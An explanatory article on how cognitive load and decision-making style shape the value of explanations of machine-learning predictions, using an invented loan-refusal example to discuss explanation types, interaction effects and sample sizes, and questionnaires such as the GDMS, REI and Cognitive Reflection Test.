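# How cognitive load and decision-making style affect the value people find in explanations of machine-learning predictions

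## What would it mean for load or style to change the value of an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to tell people why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals use them to flag likely diagnoses, and streaming services use them to pick films. The most accurate models are often "black boxes", which combine so many inputs in such complex ways that nobody can tell from the model itself why it made a prediction. An explanation is a statement or display that gives the reason for one prediction. Some people are legally entitled to one. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, point out that European data-protection law gives people affected by automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about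 the logic involved".

Early work in the field mostly checked whether explanations described the model correctly, and tests on people came later. Of the 73 papers with user tests that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 68 appeared in 2021 or later. Results in this literature often conflict. For instance, explanations that contrast a decision with its alternative improved people's decisions in an emotion-recognition task, but elsewhere failed to align people's trust with the model's quality. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) blame such conflicts on too little attention to the reader and the setting. Among the reader characteristics they single out are cognitive load, roughly the mental effort a task demands, and decision-making style, a person's habitual way of reaching decisions.

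### One refused loan, five explanations

Dana, an invented applicant, asks a bank for $10,000. She earns $40,000 a year, owes $18,000, missed two card payments in the past year, has held the same job for eight months and has never defaulted on a loan. The bank's model estimates an applicant's chance of repaying. The average applicant gets 75%, the bank lends at 70% or more, and Dana gets 58%. The bank could explain the refusal in any of these ways.

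| Type | What Dana would read |
|---|---|
| Feature-importance | Average applicant: 75%. Missed payments −14 points, debts −9, short time in job −3, income +6, no past default +3. You: 58%. |
| Example-based | Five past borrowers had incomes, debts and payment records close to yours. Two of them did not repay. |
| Rule-based | If an applicant missed two or more payments in the past year and owes more than 40% of a year's income, then the bank refuses the loan. |
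| Counterfactual | If you had missed no payments in the past year, you would have got the loan. |
| Complete | We refused the loan because you missed two payments, owe $18,000 on an income of $40,000 and have been in your job for only eight months. Your income and your record on past loans counted for you, but not enough. |

All five explanations fit the same prediction, but they give Dana different information and different work to do. The counterfactual is the shortest and easiest to act on. It omits the debts because clearing them would have raised the estimate only to 67%, still below the bank's threshold. Dana could work that out from the feature-importance version, but only by summing the contributions, and only if they are additive. The example-based version requires a judgement about whether those five borrowers really resemble Dana. The rule-based version requires Dana to check two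 conditions and deduce the conclusion.

Researchers also divide explanations into narrower types. Ahn and Alikhani wrote six texts for each of their scenarios: one complete explanation, one counterfactual, two "contrastive" and two "case-based". The contrastive ones compare the applicant with someone who got the loan, or with the applicant's own past self when the outcome was favourable. The case-based ones compare the applicant with others who got the same outcome, either on a few factors or on all of them. Riefle, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *On the Influence of Cognitive Styles on Users' Understanding of Explanations*, used example-based, rule-based and feature-importance explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used those three and counterfactuals. The three studies have few explanation types in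 common, so any disagreement among their results may come from differences in the explanations as easily as from differences in the people.

### The applicant and the loan officer

Dana is a decision subject, a person the system makes decisions about. If the model only advises and a loan officer called Lee makes the final decision, Lee is an assisted decision-maker. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) separates the two roles on legal grounds. Decision-makers need to understand their own liability and challenge bad advice, while decision subjects need a way to contest the outcome, often against an organisation with little reason to help them.

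Lay people can play either part in an experiment. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) put participants in Dana's position by giving each of them the persona of a small-business owner who repeatedly applies for loans, pays a cost each time, and can also pay for an uncertain chance of becoming better qualified. Ahn and Alikhani simply had participants read a scenario about a decision and rank the explanations. Cau and Spano put 288 participants in Lee's position and had them accept or reject eight loan requests. The loan task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) had two steps. Participants first judged an applicant on their own from eleven features, then saw the model's advice and its explanation and could change their answer. Without the first step, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant had followed the advice or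 already agreed with it.

The role matters because Dana wants to know whether the refusal was fair and what to do next, while Lee wants to know whether the model is wrong about this applicant. "No missed payments and you would have got the loan" gives Dana a plan, but it gives Lee at most a hint about how sensitive the model is to one input. Dana also makes no lending decision, so a study can't score Dana's lending accuracy. Results from one role may apply to the other, but that needs evidence.

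### What studies count as value

Kim and colleagues found 30 different outcomes in the user studies they reviewed. Six of these, or similar ones, appear very often in research on load and style.

People report their own preference, perceived understanding and trust. Preference is which explanation they choose or rank highest. Perceived understanding is how well they say they understand the model or its prediction. Riefle and colleagues measured it by agreement with statements such as "From the explanations, I understand how the AI works." In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help its user when the outcome is uncertain.

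Measured understanding is scored with a test that has right and wrong answers. In one question, Riefle and colleagues asked whether the model's prediction for a phone customer would change if the customer had a different monthly charge. The equivalent question for Dana is whether the bank would have made the loan if Dana had owed nothing. The answer is no, but someone who read only the counterfactual couldn't know that.

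Decision accuracy and overreliance describe Lee's decisions. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Overreliance means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers need to measure both accuracy and reliance, as an invented case shows. Lee handles ten applications, and the model is right about eight. If Lee accepts every recommendation, accuracy is 80%, but overreliance is 100% because Lee accepts both wrong recommendations. A more suspicious officer who rejects both wrong recommendations and three of the right ones has no overreliance, but an accuracy of 70%.

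Studies measure some of these outcomes much more often than others. Of the 77 user studies in the review by Kim and colleagues, 46 measured trust in the system, 31 measured understanding of the system, 22 measured satisfaction with the explanation and 20 measured task performance. The review's search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which inflates the top two counts. Even so, the literature covers how people feel much more than what they can do.

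That matters because the outcomes often don't move together. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, yet counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. Trust is also a weak guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust ratings and how often they followed the system's advice. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, and about 7% of the variation in how often they used the explanation to reach a decision. So a finding that intuitive people prefer short explanations doesn't show whether they learn less from long ones or make worse decisions with them.

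### Load, style and two kinds of thinking

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Researchers commonly divide it into load from the difficulty of the material, from its presentation, and from the effort of learning from it. For explanations, it matters just as much whether the load comes from the explanation itself or from the reader's circumstances, such as a deadline or a second task. Dana has to keep five facts in mind to follow the complete version but only one to follow the counterfactual. Lee has less working memory free for the same text at the end of a long queue than on a quiet morning.

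Decision-making style is a habit, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. People with a rational style search for information and weigh the alternatives systematically. People with an intuitive style rely on hunches, feelings and first impressions. Riefle and colleagues treat style as stable over time and across tasks, whereas load can rise and fall within a minute. Style is also different from ability, since someone who can work through Dana's feature-importance figures may still habitually go with a first impression.

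Dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind, give one reason to expect both load and style to matter. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe Type 1 processes as running on their own without needing working memory. Type 2 processes rely heavily on working memory and make hypothetical thinking possible. Type 1 produces a default response, which Type 2 may or may not revise. Dana sees the words "missed payments" and immediately feels that the refusal was unfair, or that it was deserved. Working out whether a smaller debt would have led to approval requires Type 2 thinking, and a heavy load leaves less working memory for it.

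Popular accounts go further and describe two separate systems, one fast, unconscious, automatic and error-prone, the other slow, conscious, controlled and correct. The main objection is that these features do not reliably occur together. *The Insidious Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018) argues that nobody has ever shown them to be correlated. *Dual Process Theory* points out that six either-or features allow 64 combinations, while a strict two-system view requires the mind to use only two of them. Evans and Stanovich concede much of this. They have dropped the labels "System 1" and "System 2", and they reject the ideas that fast thinking always causes the errors and that deliberate thinking always gives the right answer. They still distinguish autonomous thinking from thinking that uses working memory. Melnikoff and Bargh reply that a type with one defining feature, correlated with nothing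 else, has no predictive value.

Despite that reply, load can still be expected to interfere with deliberate reading, because this follows from the definition alone. The expectation that intuitive readers will be quicker or make more mistakes does depend on the other features, so it needs separate evidence. The wider dispute continues. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* describes the view that fast and slow thinking differ only in degree, for example in how much they involve working memory. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, describe a family of theories rather than a single model, and discuss recent accounts in which deliberate thinking is an organisation of automatic processes rather than a rival system.

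Another easy mistake is to treat a type of process as a type of person, which Evans and Stanovich warn against. They hold that everyone uses Type 1 processes constantly, and they place thinking styles on a continuum within Type 2 processing. On their account, an intuitive person is someone who deliberates in a certain way, or less thoroughly.

### Main effects, moderators and mediators

Suppose an experimenter splits people into two equal groups, gives one a detailed explanation of Dana's refusal and the other a brief one, and asks everyone to rate the explanation they received from 1 to 5. Half of each group has a rational style and half an intuitive one. The ratings below are invented.

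| | Brief | Detailed | Effect of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational readers | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
| Intuitive readers | 3.9 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| Everyone | 3.75 | 3.85 | +0.1 |

The main effect of detail is its average effect across all readers, which is only 0.1 of a point. But detail adds 0.6 for rational readers and subtracts 0.4 for intuitive ones, a difference of 1.0 between the two effects. Style is therefore a moderator, a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction.

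The standard way to test for it is a regression with a product term:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2M + b3XM

Y is the rating. X is 1 for a detailed explanation and 0 for a brief one, and M is 1 for a rational reader and 0 for an intuitive one. For the invented ratings, b0 = 3.9, b1 = −0.4, b2 = −0.3 and b3 = 1.0. The effect of detail is b1 + b3M, which is −0.4 for intuitive readers and +0.6 for rational readers. Only b3 measures moderation, because it is the difference between these two effects. If it were zero, detail would have the same effect on everybody. The coefficient b1 is the effect of detail on intuitive readers, and b2 is the gap between rational and intuitive readers' ratings of the brief explanation.

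The signs of b1 and b2 depend on how the experimenter codes the variables. If both are coded as −0.5 and +0.5, the same four average ratings give b1 = 0.1 and b2 = 0.2, so both coefficients have changed sign, while b3 is still 1.0.

Gelman recommends the centred coding because b1 is then the average effect, which is what most readers expect it to be.

Two mistakes are common. One is to treat b2 as evidence for tailoring. If rational people rate every explanation higher, style predicts ratings, but the same explanation is still best for everyone. The other is to conclude that the groups differ because detail has a significant effect among rational readers but not among intuitive ones. The two effects may be nearly the same size, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many interaction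 studies appear to succeed. Even a real b3 need not favour tailoring. If detail had added 0.6 to ratings for rational readers and 0.2 for intuitive ones, style would moderate its effect, but a bank interested only in ratings should still give everyone the detailed text.

By contrast, a mediator is a variable through which another variable has its effect. In another invented example, suppose that detail raises a reader's load by one point and each extra point of load lowers the rating by 0.3. Detail then has an indirect effect of −0.3 through load. If the added information itself raises the rating by 0.4, the total effect is again +0.1. This near-zero average would hide both the benefit of the information and the harm from the load, and a designer who presented the same information more clearly might reduce the harm without losing the benefit.

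The load that an explanation causes may mediate its effect on value, while the load that a reader already has from a deadline or a second task may moderate that effect. Decision-making style cannot mediate the effect of an explanation, because reading one explanation does not change a lifelong habit. Style can still affect value indirectly if people with a rational style are more motivated to look for reasons and that motivation affects what they value. Ahn and Alikhani fitted path models with indirect effects of this sort, whereas Riefle and colleagues stated their hypotheses as moderation. Mediation is harder to establish because an experimenter can randomly assign explanations but not the load that each reader then feels, so something else about the reader may affect both the load and the rating.

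### Why interactions need so many people

Moderation has a practical drawback: it takes a large sample to detect. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the figure in his title from a balanced two-by-two design like the one above. Let N be the number of people and σ the standard deviation of ratings within each cell. The main effect is a difference between two averages of N/2 people each, with a standard error of

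√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 people each, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

exactly twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the ratio of effect to error is a quarter of what it was. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, and making up a factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

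For example, detail might raise ratings by 0.5 for rational readers and 0.3 for intuitive ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The main effect is the average of the two, 0.4, and the interaction is the difference, 0.2. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, which requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. A study would need 196 people to detect the main effect with that power and 3,136 to detect the interaction.

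A researcher who stops at 196 participants has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Any statistically significant estimate would exaggerate it, because the true value is too small to reach significance in a sample of that size. Gelman calculates that such estimates would average more than three times the true value. Data Colada similarly warns that if a first study of 100 people finds an effect, a second study testing a moderator that reduces the effect by 70% needs 800 people for the same power.

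The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. If the effects are 10 in one group and 30 in the other, the factor is four, and if they are 0 and 40, the interaction and the main effect need equal samples. The invented ratings for Dana's explanations are more extreme because the effect reverses. With σ = 1, detecting the interaction of 1.0 would take about 126 people, while detecting the average effect of 0.1 would take 3,136. The sample needed to detect an interaction therefore depends heavily on whether rational and intuitive readers want opposite things or want the same things to different degrees.

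Actual samples fall between these figures. In the review by Kim and colleagues, studies of lay people who were not the system's intended users averaged 165 participants. Ahn and Alikhani analysed 698 responses, and their planned minimum of 636 was calculated for a comparison between groups, which is a main effect. Each of their participants ranked all six explanations. Comparing ratings within the same person removes some noise, but the interaction still has twice the standard error of the main effect. Error in the style questionnaire makes the interaction harder to detect because it shrinks the b3 that a study can observe. Samples of a few hundred can detect a full reversal like the one in the invented table but will usually miss a difference of degree, so style may still have a modest effect when such a study finds no moderation.

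## How is decision-making style measured?

In the invented ratings of Dana's explanations, every reader was already labeled rational or intuitive. A real study has to get those labels from a questionnaire or a short test. Five instruments are widely used, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Instrument | Items | What it scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS) | 25 | Rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous styles | "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way." |
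| Decision Styles Scale | 10 | Rational and intuitive styles | "I rely on my first impressions when making decisions." |
| Rational-Experiential Inventory (REI) | 40 | Rational and experiential (intuitive) thinking | "I enjoy solving problems that require hard thinking." |
| Need for Cognition Scale | 34, 18 or 6 | Need for cognition | Whether the respondent prefers a hard, important task to one that takes little thought |
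| Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) | 3, more in later versions | Number of correct answers | Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? |

### Habits of deciding

Scott and Bruce published the General Decision Making Style (GDMS) questionnaire in 1995. Respondents rate 25 statements about how they make important decisions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and get a separate score for each of five styles: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous. *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)*, a reference page from the Canadian business school UBC Sauder, gives example statements for each style. "I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people" counts towards the dependent style, "I avoid making important decisions until the pressure is on" towards the avoidant style, and "I generally make snap decisions"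 towards the spontaneous style.

Scott and Bruce planned only four styles. The fifth, the spontaneous style, emerged from a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. Their samples were 1,441 men in the military, two groups of students (84 and 229 people) and 189 engineers. The scales' internal consistency, or how closely the answers within one scale agree, ranged from .68 to .94. Researchers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha and generally want at least .7.

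The intuitive and spontaneous styles have remained hard to separate. Alacreu-Crespo, Fuentes and colleagues (2019) report in *Spanish validation of General Decision-Making Style scale* that, in most later tests of the questionnaire, the statement "When making decisions, I do what seems natural at the moment" was related to both styles. They left it out of their Spanish version, which they tested on 661 students, and then had to drop two of the five intuitive statements. One of these, "I generally make decisions that feel right to me", was only weakly related to the statements about hunches, perhaps because a decision can also feel right after a week of research. The five scales of the Spanish version had alphas from .72 to .91, with the rational scale lowest.

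*The Development and Validation of the Rational and Intuitive Decision Styles Scale* (Hamilton, Shih and Mohammed, 2016) presents a shorter questionnaire designed to fix conceptual and statistical problems in existing ones. It measures only the rational and intuitive styles, and the paper reports a clear factor structure and high internal consistency in five independent samples. A typical rational statement is "I thoroughly evaluate decision alternatives before making a final choice", and a typical intuitive one is "My initial hunch about decisions is generally what I follow."

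In their experiment on explanations, Riefle and colleagues report using "six-item scales" by Hamilton. The original has ten items, five for each style, all listed in UBC Sauder's *Decision Styles Scale (DSS)*. Riefle and colleagues may have added an item or miscounted. If they added one, the published reliability figures no longer strictly apply.

All these questionnaires treat intuition as one thing. Pretz, Brookings and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a new measure of intuition*, divide it into three types. Holistic intuition combines many sources of information without analysing them, inferential intuition is analysis that has become automatic, and affective intuition relies on feelings. Lee, who has read loan applications for 20 years, might spot a bad risk by inferential intuition, while Dana might go by a feeling about the bank. Both could strongly agree with "I make decisions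 based on intuition". Researchers are still developing finer scales. Çetin and Launer (2026), in *Validating the rational and intuitive decision-making*, tested a questionnaire with several subdimensions across countries and found meaningful differences between the national samples.

### Liking to think

The Rational Experiential Inventory (REI) is based on a theory that everyone has a rational system and an experiential system, which work side by side. Epstein et al. (1996), in *Individual-differences in intuitive-experiential and analytical-rational thinking styles*, presented the first version, which had 19 items from the Need for Cognition Scale and 12 new ones about faith in intuition. Reyna and Ortiz (2016), in *Psychometric study of the Rational Experiential Inventory among undergraduate Argentinean students*, describe two problems with it. Most of the rational items were about liking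 to think, while most of the intuitive ones were about being good at intuition. In addition, 14 of the 19 rational items were worded negatively and all the intuitive ones positively, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have looked intuitive.

*The relation of rational and experiential information processing styles to personality* (Pacini and Epstein, 1999) introduced the 40-item version that most researchers now use. It has ten items each for rational ability, rational engagement, experiential ability and experiential engagement, where engagement means enjoying that way of thinking and relying on it. For example, "I have a logical mind" measures rational ability, and "I enjoy intellectual challenges" measures rational engagement. About half the items are reverse-scored. In the scoring code on PsyToolkit, a website for running psychology experiments, a rating of 4 on "I don't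 like to have to do a lot of thinking" becomes 6 − 4 = 2 points.

One item overlaps with what research on explanations measures. People lose points for rational engagement if they agree that knowing an answer is good enough without understanding the reasoning behind it. If a study finds that people with higher rational scores value explanations more, a little of that result comes from asking nearly the same question twice. The effect should be small because there are 20 rational items, but a study could check it by leaving this one out.

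Reyna and Ortiz list internal consistencies (alphas) of .86 to .90 for the rational scale and .79 to .91 for the experiential one. Studies agree less on the inventory's structure. Some couldn't separate ability from engagement, and in others the experiential items split into positively and negatively worded ones, which probably reflects how people respond to wording. Among 193 Argentinian students, 12 of the 40 items loaded too weakly on either main factor, so Reyna and Ortiz cut the inventory to 28. Internal consistency is lower in shorter forms, and *The REIm-13* reports only .52 to .68 for a 13-item form tested on 920 Australian adults.

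The Need for Cognition Scale is older and measures only how much people seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Cacioppo and Petty introduced it in 1982. They wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that separated university teachers from assembly-line workers. These groups also differ in education, so the scale may partly measure that. An 18-item version correlates at .95 with the 34-item one. In *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018) developed and checked a six-item version with 1,596 people in the United States and Britain.

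They chose the items that best distinguished people with different levels of the trait. Six items did almost as well as 18, with an alpha of .90 against .94 in the American sample and .86 against .91 in the British one. The formula for alpha shows why. With k items and an average correlation of r between them,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The six items had an average correlation of .60 in the American sample, which gives an alpha of 3.6 / 4 = .90. The 12 items left out had an average correlation of only .41, so their alpha was .89 even though there were twice as many. These figures may not hold for other groups. *Need for cognition, academic self-efficacy and parental education* reports an alpha of .76 for a German translation of the same six items.

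The formula also gives the reliability of a single item, which is what Ahn and Alikhani used for each style. When k is 1, alpha equals r, or .5 to .6 for items as good as these. Measurement error shrinks an interaction, so the sample needed to detect one grows roughly in proportion to one divided by the reliability. A reliability of .9 therefore adds about 11% to the sample, while a reliability of .5 doubles it.

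Short versions of the need for cognition scale have failed to show effects that longer versions found. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues mention an unpublished study in which a two-item version failed to show that need for cognition changes how policy cues affect attitudes, although longer versions reliably showed it. A large replication project used an unvalidated six-item version and failed to reproduce the classic result that need for cognition changes how much the strength of an argument matters to people. Other researchers later reproduced it with all 18 items. Both effects are interactions, the same kind of effect researchers look for when they study whether decision-making style changes the value people find in explanations.

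### A test with tempting wrong answers

Questionnaires depend on people knowing themselves and answering honestly. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive reflection and decision making*, offered a test instead. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

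The arithmetic in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is easy, but people have to notice that they need to do it. Frederick described the test as measuring the "ability or disposition" to resist the first response that comes to mind, which leaves open whether a score reflects what people can do or what they tend to do. Need for cognition is clearly a disposition, but the CRT might measure a disposition, general ability, or just skill with numbers.

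Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, argued that the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) predicts good decisions because it measures numeric ability. They used people's wrong answers to calculate separate scores for reflection and numeric ability from the same test. Someone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball question has probably not checked, while someone who answers 7 cents has doubted the obvious answer but got the sum wrong. In two studies, numeric ability accounted for the link between the CRT and good decisions, and reflection added nothing. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, compared CRT questions with standard maths problems that had no tempting wrong answer, and concluded that the CRT was just another maths test.

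Attali and Bar-Hillel then joined Frederick and others in an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), they gave 4,407 people eight CRT questions and eight maths questions of similar difficulty from a graduate entrance exam. They used both scores to predict arithmetic skill, beliefs (for example about evolution and the paranormal), choices involving delay and risk, and performance on trick questions that needed no maths. Each coefficient below is the number of standard deviations an outcome rises when one score rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

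| Outcome | Maths test | CRT |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic skill | .51 | .22 |
| Beliefs | .17 | .29 |
| Choices about delay and risk | .09 | .23 |
| Trick questions without maths | .12 | .46 |

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) predicted arithmetic worse than the maths test did, but predicted everything else better. Meyer and colleagues then told people which CRT questions they had got wrong and let them try again, which raised the average score from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. With both scores in the same regression, the first score was the better predictor of choices about delay and risk (a coefficient of .28, against .02 for the corrected score) and of answers to trick questions (.48 against .08). The corrected score was the better predictor only of arithmetic and maths, and the two scores predicted beliefs about equally well. This suggests that the CRT isn't simply a maths test, because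 removing careless mistakes should then have made it a better predictor.

This is good evidence that the CRT measures something besides maths, but the two are hard to separate. CRT and maths scores correlated at .75, or .88 after correction for measurement error, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest claims rely on such corrections. This overlap makes research on explanations harder to interpret. Dana, for example, has to add up percentage points to use the feature-importance version. If people with high CRT scores get more out of it, they may be more reflective or just better at adding. A separate numeracy test would help to tell which.

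Another problem, which Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016) warn about in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, is that many people in research panels already know the questions. The bat-and-ball question appears in Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. A panel member who remembers that the obvious answer is wrong has had much the same hint as the people whom Meyer and colleagues told about their mistakes, so for that person the CRT may work more like an ordinary maths test.

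It is less clear how much repeated exposure to the questions distorts the results. *Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time* (Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand, 2023) found that performance was stable, so exposure probably does not greatly change how people rank, though everyone's score could still rise. Researchers can also change the questions. Meyer and colleagues replaced the bat and ball with a drill and a hammer that cost $330 together, with the drill costing $300 more. When asked the price of the hammer, 26% gave the right answer, $15, and 67% said $30. New numbers stop people from repeating a remembered answer but not from remembering the trick. Verbal versions also avoid most of the maths. *Tell Us What You Really Think* gives the example of a runner who overtakes the person in second place. Many people first think the runner is now in first place, but the runner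 is in second.

### One dimension or two?

Some researchers measure rational and intuitive decision-making as opposite ends of a single scale. *The Influence of Leader-Follower Cognitive Style Similarity on Followers' Organizational Citizenship Behaviors* describes one such measure, the Cognitive Style Index, a questionnaire for management research that scores people from highly intuitive to highly analytic. The paper notes that whether the two styles are opposites is still controversial.

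In the Spanish GDMS study, Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues found a correlation of only −.07 between the rational and intuitive styles. If the two styles were opposite ends of one dimension, the correlation would be close to −1, or about −.76 given the reliability of the two scales (.72 and .80). The rational style correlated much more strongly with the spontaneous style (−.46). It seems that the opposite of careful deciding is haste, and that many people who trust their hunches also look things up.

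This evidence may be flawed because the statements in the Hamilton scale are all positively worded, as are the examples from the GDMS, so people who agree with everything score high on both styles. This pushes the correlation upwards and could hide some real opposition. But Pacini and Epstein also found the two main scales of the REI, which has many reverse-scored items, to be independent. Factor analyses are weaker evidence, since many use a method that forces the factors to be uncorrelated. Overall, the case for two dimensions is strong, at least for what people say about themselves.

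Separate scores for rational and intuitive style can also predict outcomes that a single scale running from one to the other cannot, because a single scale can't represent someone who does both. In a study on UBC Sauder's list, pharmaceutical professionals who had recently changed roles tended to fit their jobs better if they took a rational approach to career decisions, and this link was stronger among those who also used intuition a lot.

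### Sorting people by their higher score

Even so, Riefle and colleagues gave people both scales in their pre-test and classified each person by the higher score. Four invented people illustrate the problem with this method. Each score is the average of five answers on the Hamilton scale.

| | Rational | Intuitive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 4.6 | 4.4 | Rational |
| Tom | 4.6 | 1.8 | Rational |
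| Marta | 2.2 | 2.0 | Rational |
| Jon | 4.4 | 4.6 | Intuitive |

Priya and Jon have almost the same scores, but a difference of one point on one statement in each scale puts them in different groups. Priya and Marta get the same label, though Priya relies heavily on both analysis and hunches and Marta relies heavily on neither. Jon is labelled "intuitive" even though his rational score is twice Marta's.

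The labels can even reverse a result. Suppose that the benefit of a detailed explanation, in rating points, is 0.5 × (rational score − 3). Priya and Tom each gain 0.8, Jon gains 0.7 and Marta loses 0.4. The "rational" group gains 0.4 on average and the "intuitive" group 0.7. A researcher would conclude that detail suits intuitive people better, even though the benefit depends only on the rational score and rises with it.

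The groups also tend to be unequal, because most people describe themselves as rational. The Spanish students averaged 4.01 on the rational scale and 3.63 on the intuitive one. If their scores were roughly normally distributed, about 64% would get the rational label. Of the 30 people in the pre-test by Riefle and colleagues, 23 were "rational" and seven "intuitive". With three explanation types, each type had two or three of the seven intuitive people.

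Sorting wastes information even when the groups are equal. Cutting a normally distributed score at its median reduces its correlation with anything else by about 20%, and a study then needs about 57% more people to make up for it. It is better to keep both scores as they are:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2R + b3I + b4XR + b5XI

Here X is the type of explanation, and R and I are the rational and intuitive scores. The coefficient b4 shows whether the effect of the explanation depends on the rational score, and b5 shows the same for the intuitive score. For the four invented people, b4 would be 0.5 and b5 zero.

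### Do the instruments agree?

Two questionnaires can have scales with the same name and still rank people differently. In the Spanish study, 300 students filled in both the GDMS and the REI. The two intuitive scales correlated at .64, which is reasonable for questionnaires with different wording. The two rational scales correlated at only .24, so they shared about 6% of their variation. Correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation only to about .3.

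The rational scales of the GDMS and the REI may agree less well because their items cover different things. The GDMS items are about searching for information and weighing options, while the REI items are about enjoying hard thinking and being good at it. Someone who dislikes puzzles may still compare eight mortgages before choosing one. So if one study finds that "rational" people prefer detailed explanations and another does not, they may have studied different kinds of people. Need for cognition and the REI's rational scale should agree much better, because the REI's first rational items came from the Need for Cognition Scale.

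### Stability over time and across decisions

Scores remain fairly stable for at least a couple of months. When 137 of the Spanish students repeated the GDMS after eight weeks, agreement was .77 for the rational style and .81 for the intuitive one, where 1 means perfect agreement. In *An examination of the general decision making style questionnaire*, Spicer and Sadler-Smith (2005) had found generally sound consistency over four weeks among British business students, but only 82 people took the retest. For the 13-item form of the REI, the figures were .64 to .74.

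People may not have the same style in every kind of decision. Scott and Bruce defined a style as a habit of reacting in a certain way "in a specific decision context", and said that it was not a personality trait. Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues likewise expect styles to depend partly on the situation. But the GDMS covers important decisions in general, so its scores can't show whether someone who researches a mortgage for weeks also researches a film. High agreement after eight weeks doesn't show this either, because people may describe themselves in the same way twice and still decide about loans and films quite differently. Researchers who use a general style score to predict what people want from a film recommender therefore assume that the habit carries over to choosing films.

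### Do people decide the way they say they do?

Scores for decision-making style predict how well people decide to some extent, but the studies below don't suggest that intuitive people are bad at deciding. UBC Sauder summarises a 2007 study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues that compared scores on the General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS) with performance on a set of decision-making tasks. Performance correlated with the rational style at .22, the avoidant style at −.21 and the spontaneous style at −.29, but had no significant correlation with the intuitive style. On a separate measure of how well people's decisions turn out, intuitive people did slightly better than average (.16). Pacini and Epstein found something similar in a game of chance, where people with a more rational style made fewer poor choices and the experiential style made no difference.

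Self-reported style is a weak predictor of performance, since a correlation of .22 corresponds to only about 5% of the variation. Stronger correlations usually come from comparing one questionnaire with another. Among undergraduates choosing a college major, for example, the rational style correlated at .49 with a survey about planning, but people who like to see themselves as organised will score high on both.

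*The predictive validity of the decision styles scale* (2017) tests the Hamilton scale against behaviour in three samples and three types of task. People with higher rational scores made more accurate decisions, and people with higher intuitive scores gave shallower explanations. But the rational style was also associated with greater speed and more use of feelings as information, which doesn't fit the picture of a slow, unemotional analyst. A high intuitive score weakened the link between rational style and speed, which is another reason to keep both scores.

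People may score higher on the rational style partly because they describe themselves favorably. Among military officers, the rational style correlated at .20 with a measure of how far people give answers that make them look good, while the intuitive style correlated at −.15. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of .22 between their six-item scale and the same tendency in 221 Americans. The CRT doesn't have this weakness because it scores correct answers rather than self-descriptions.

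## How is cognitive load measured, and which explanations cause it?

Because cognitive load can change quickly, researchers have to measure it while someone is reading an explanation or soon afterwards. A high score is ambiguous because it may come from a badly drawn chart, a hard subject, or the reader's effort to understand the explanation properly.

### One chart, three kinds of load

Most researchers start from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to explain why some lessons are hard to learn from. According to the theory, working memory limits learning because it can hold only a few elements at a time. Long-term memory has practically no limit, and it helps by grouping many elements into one. For example, a chess expert remembers a group of pieces as a unit, while a beginner has to remember each piece separately.

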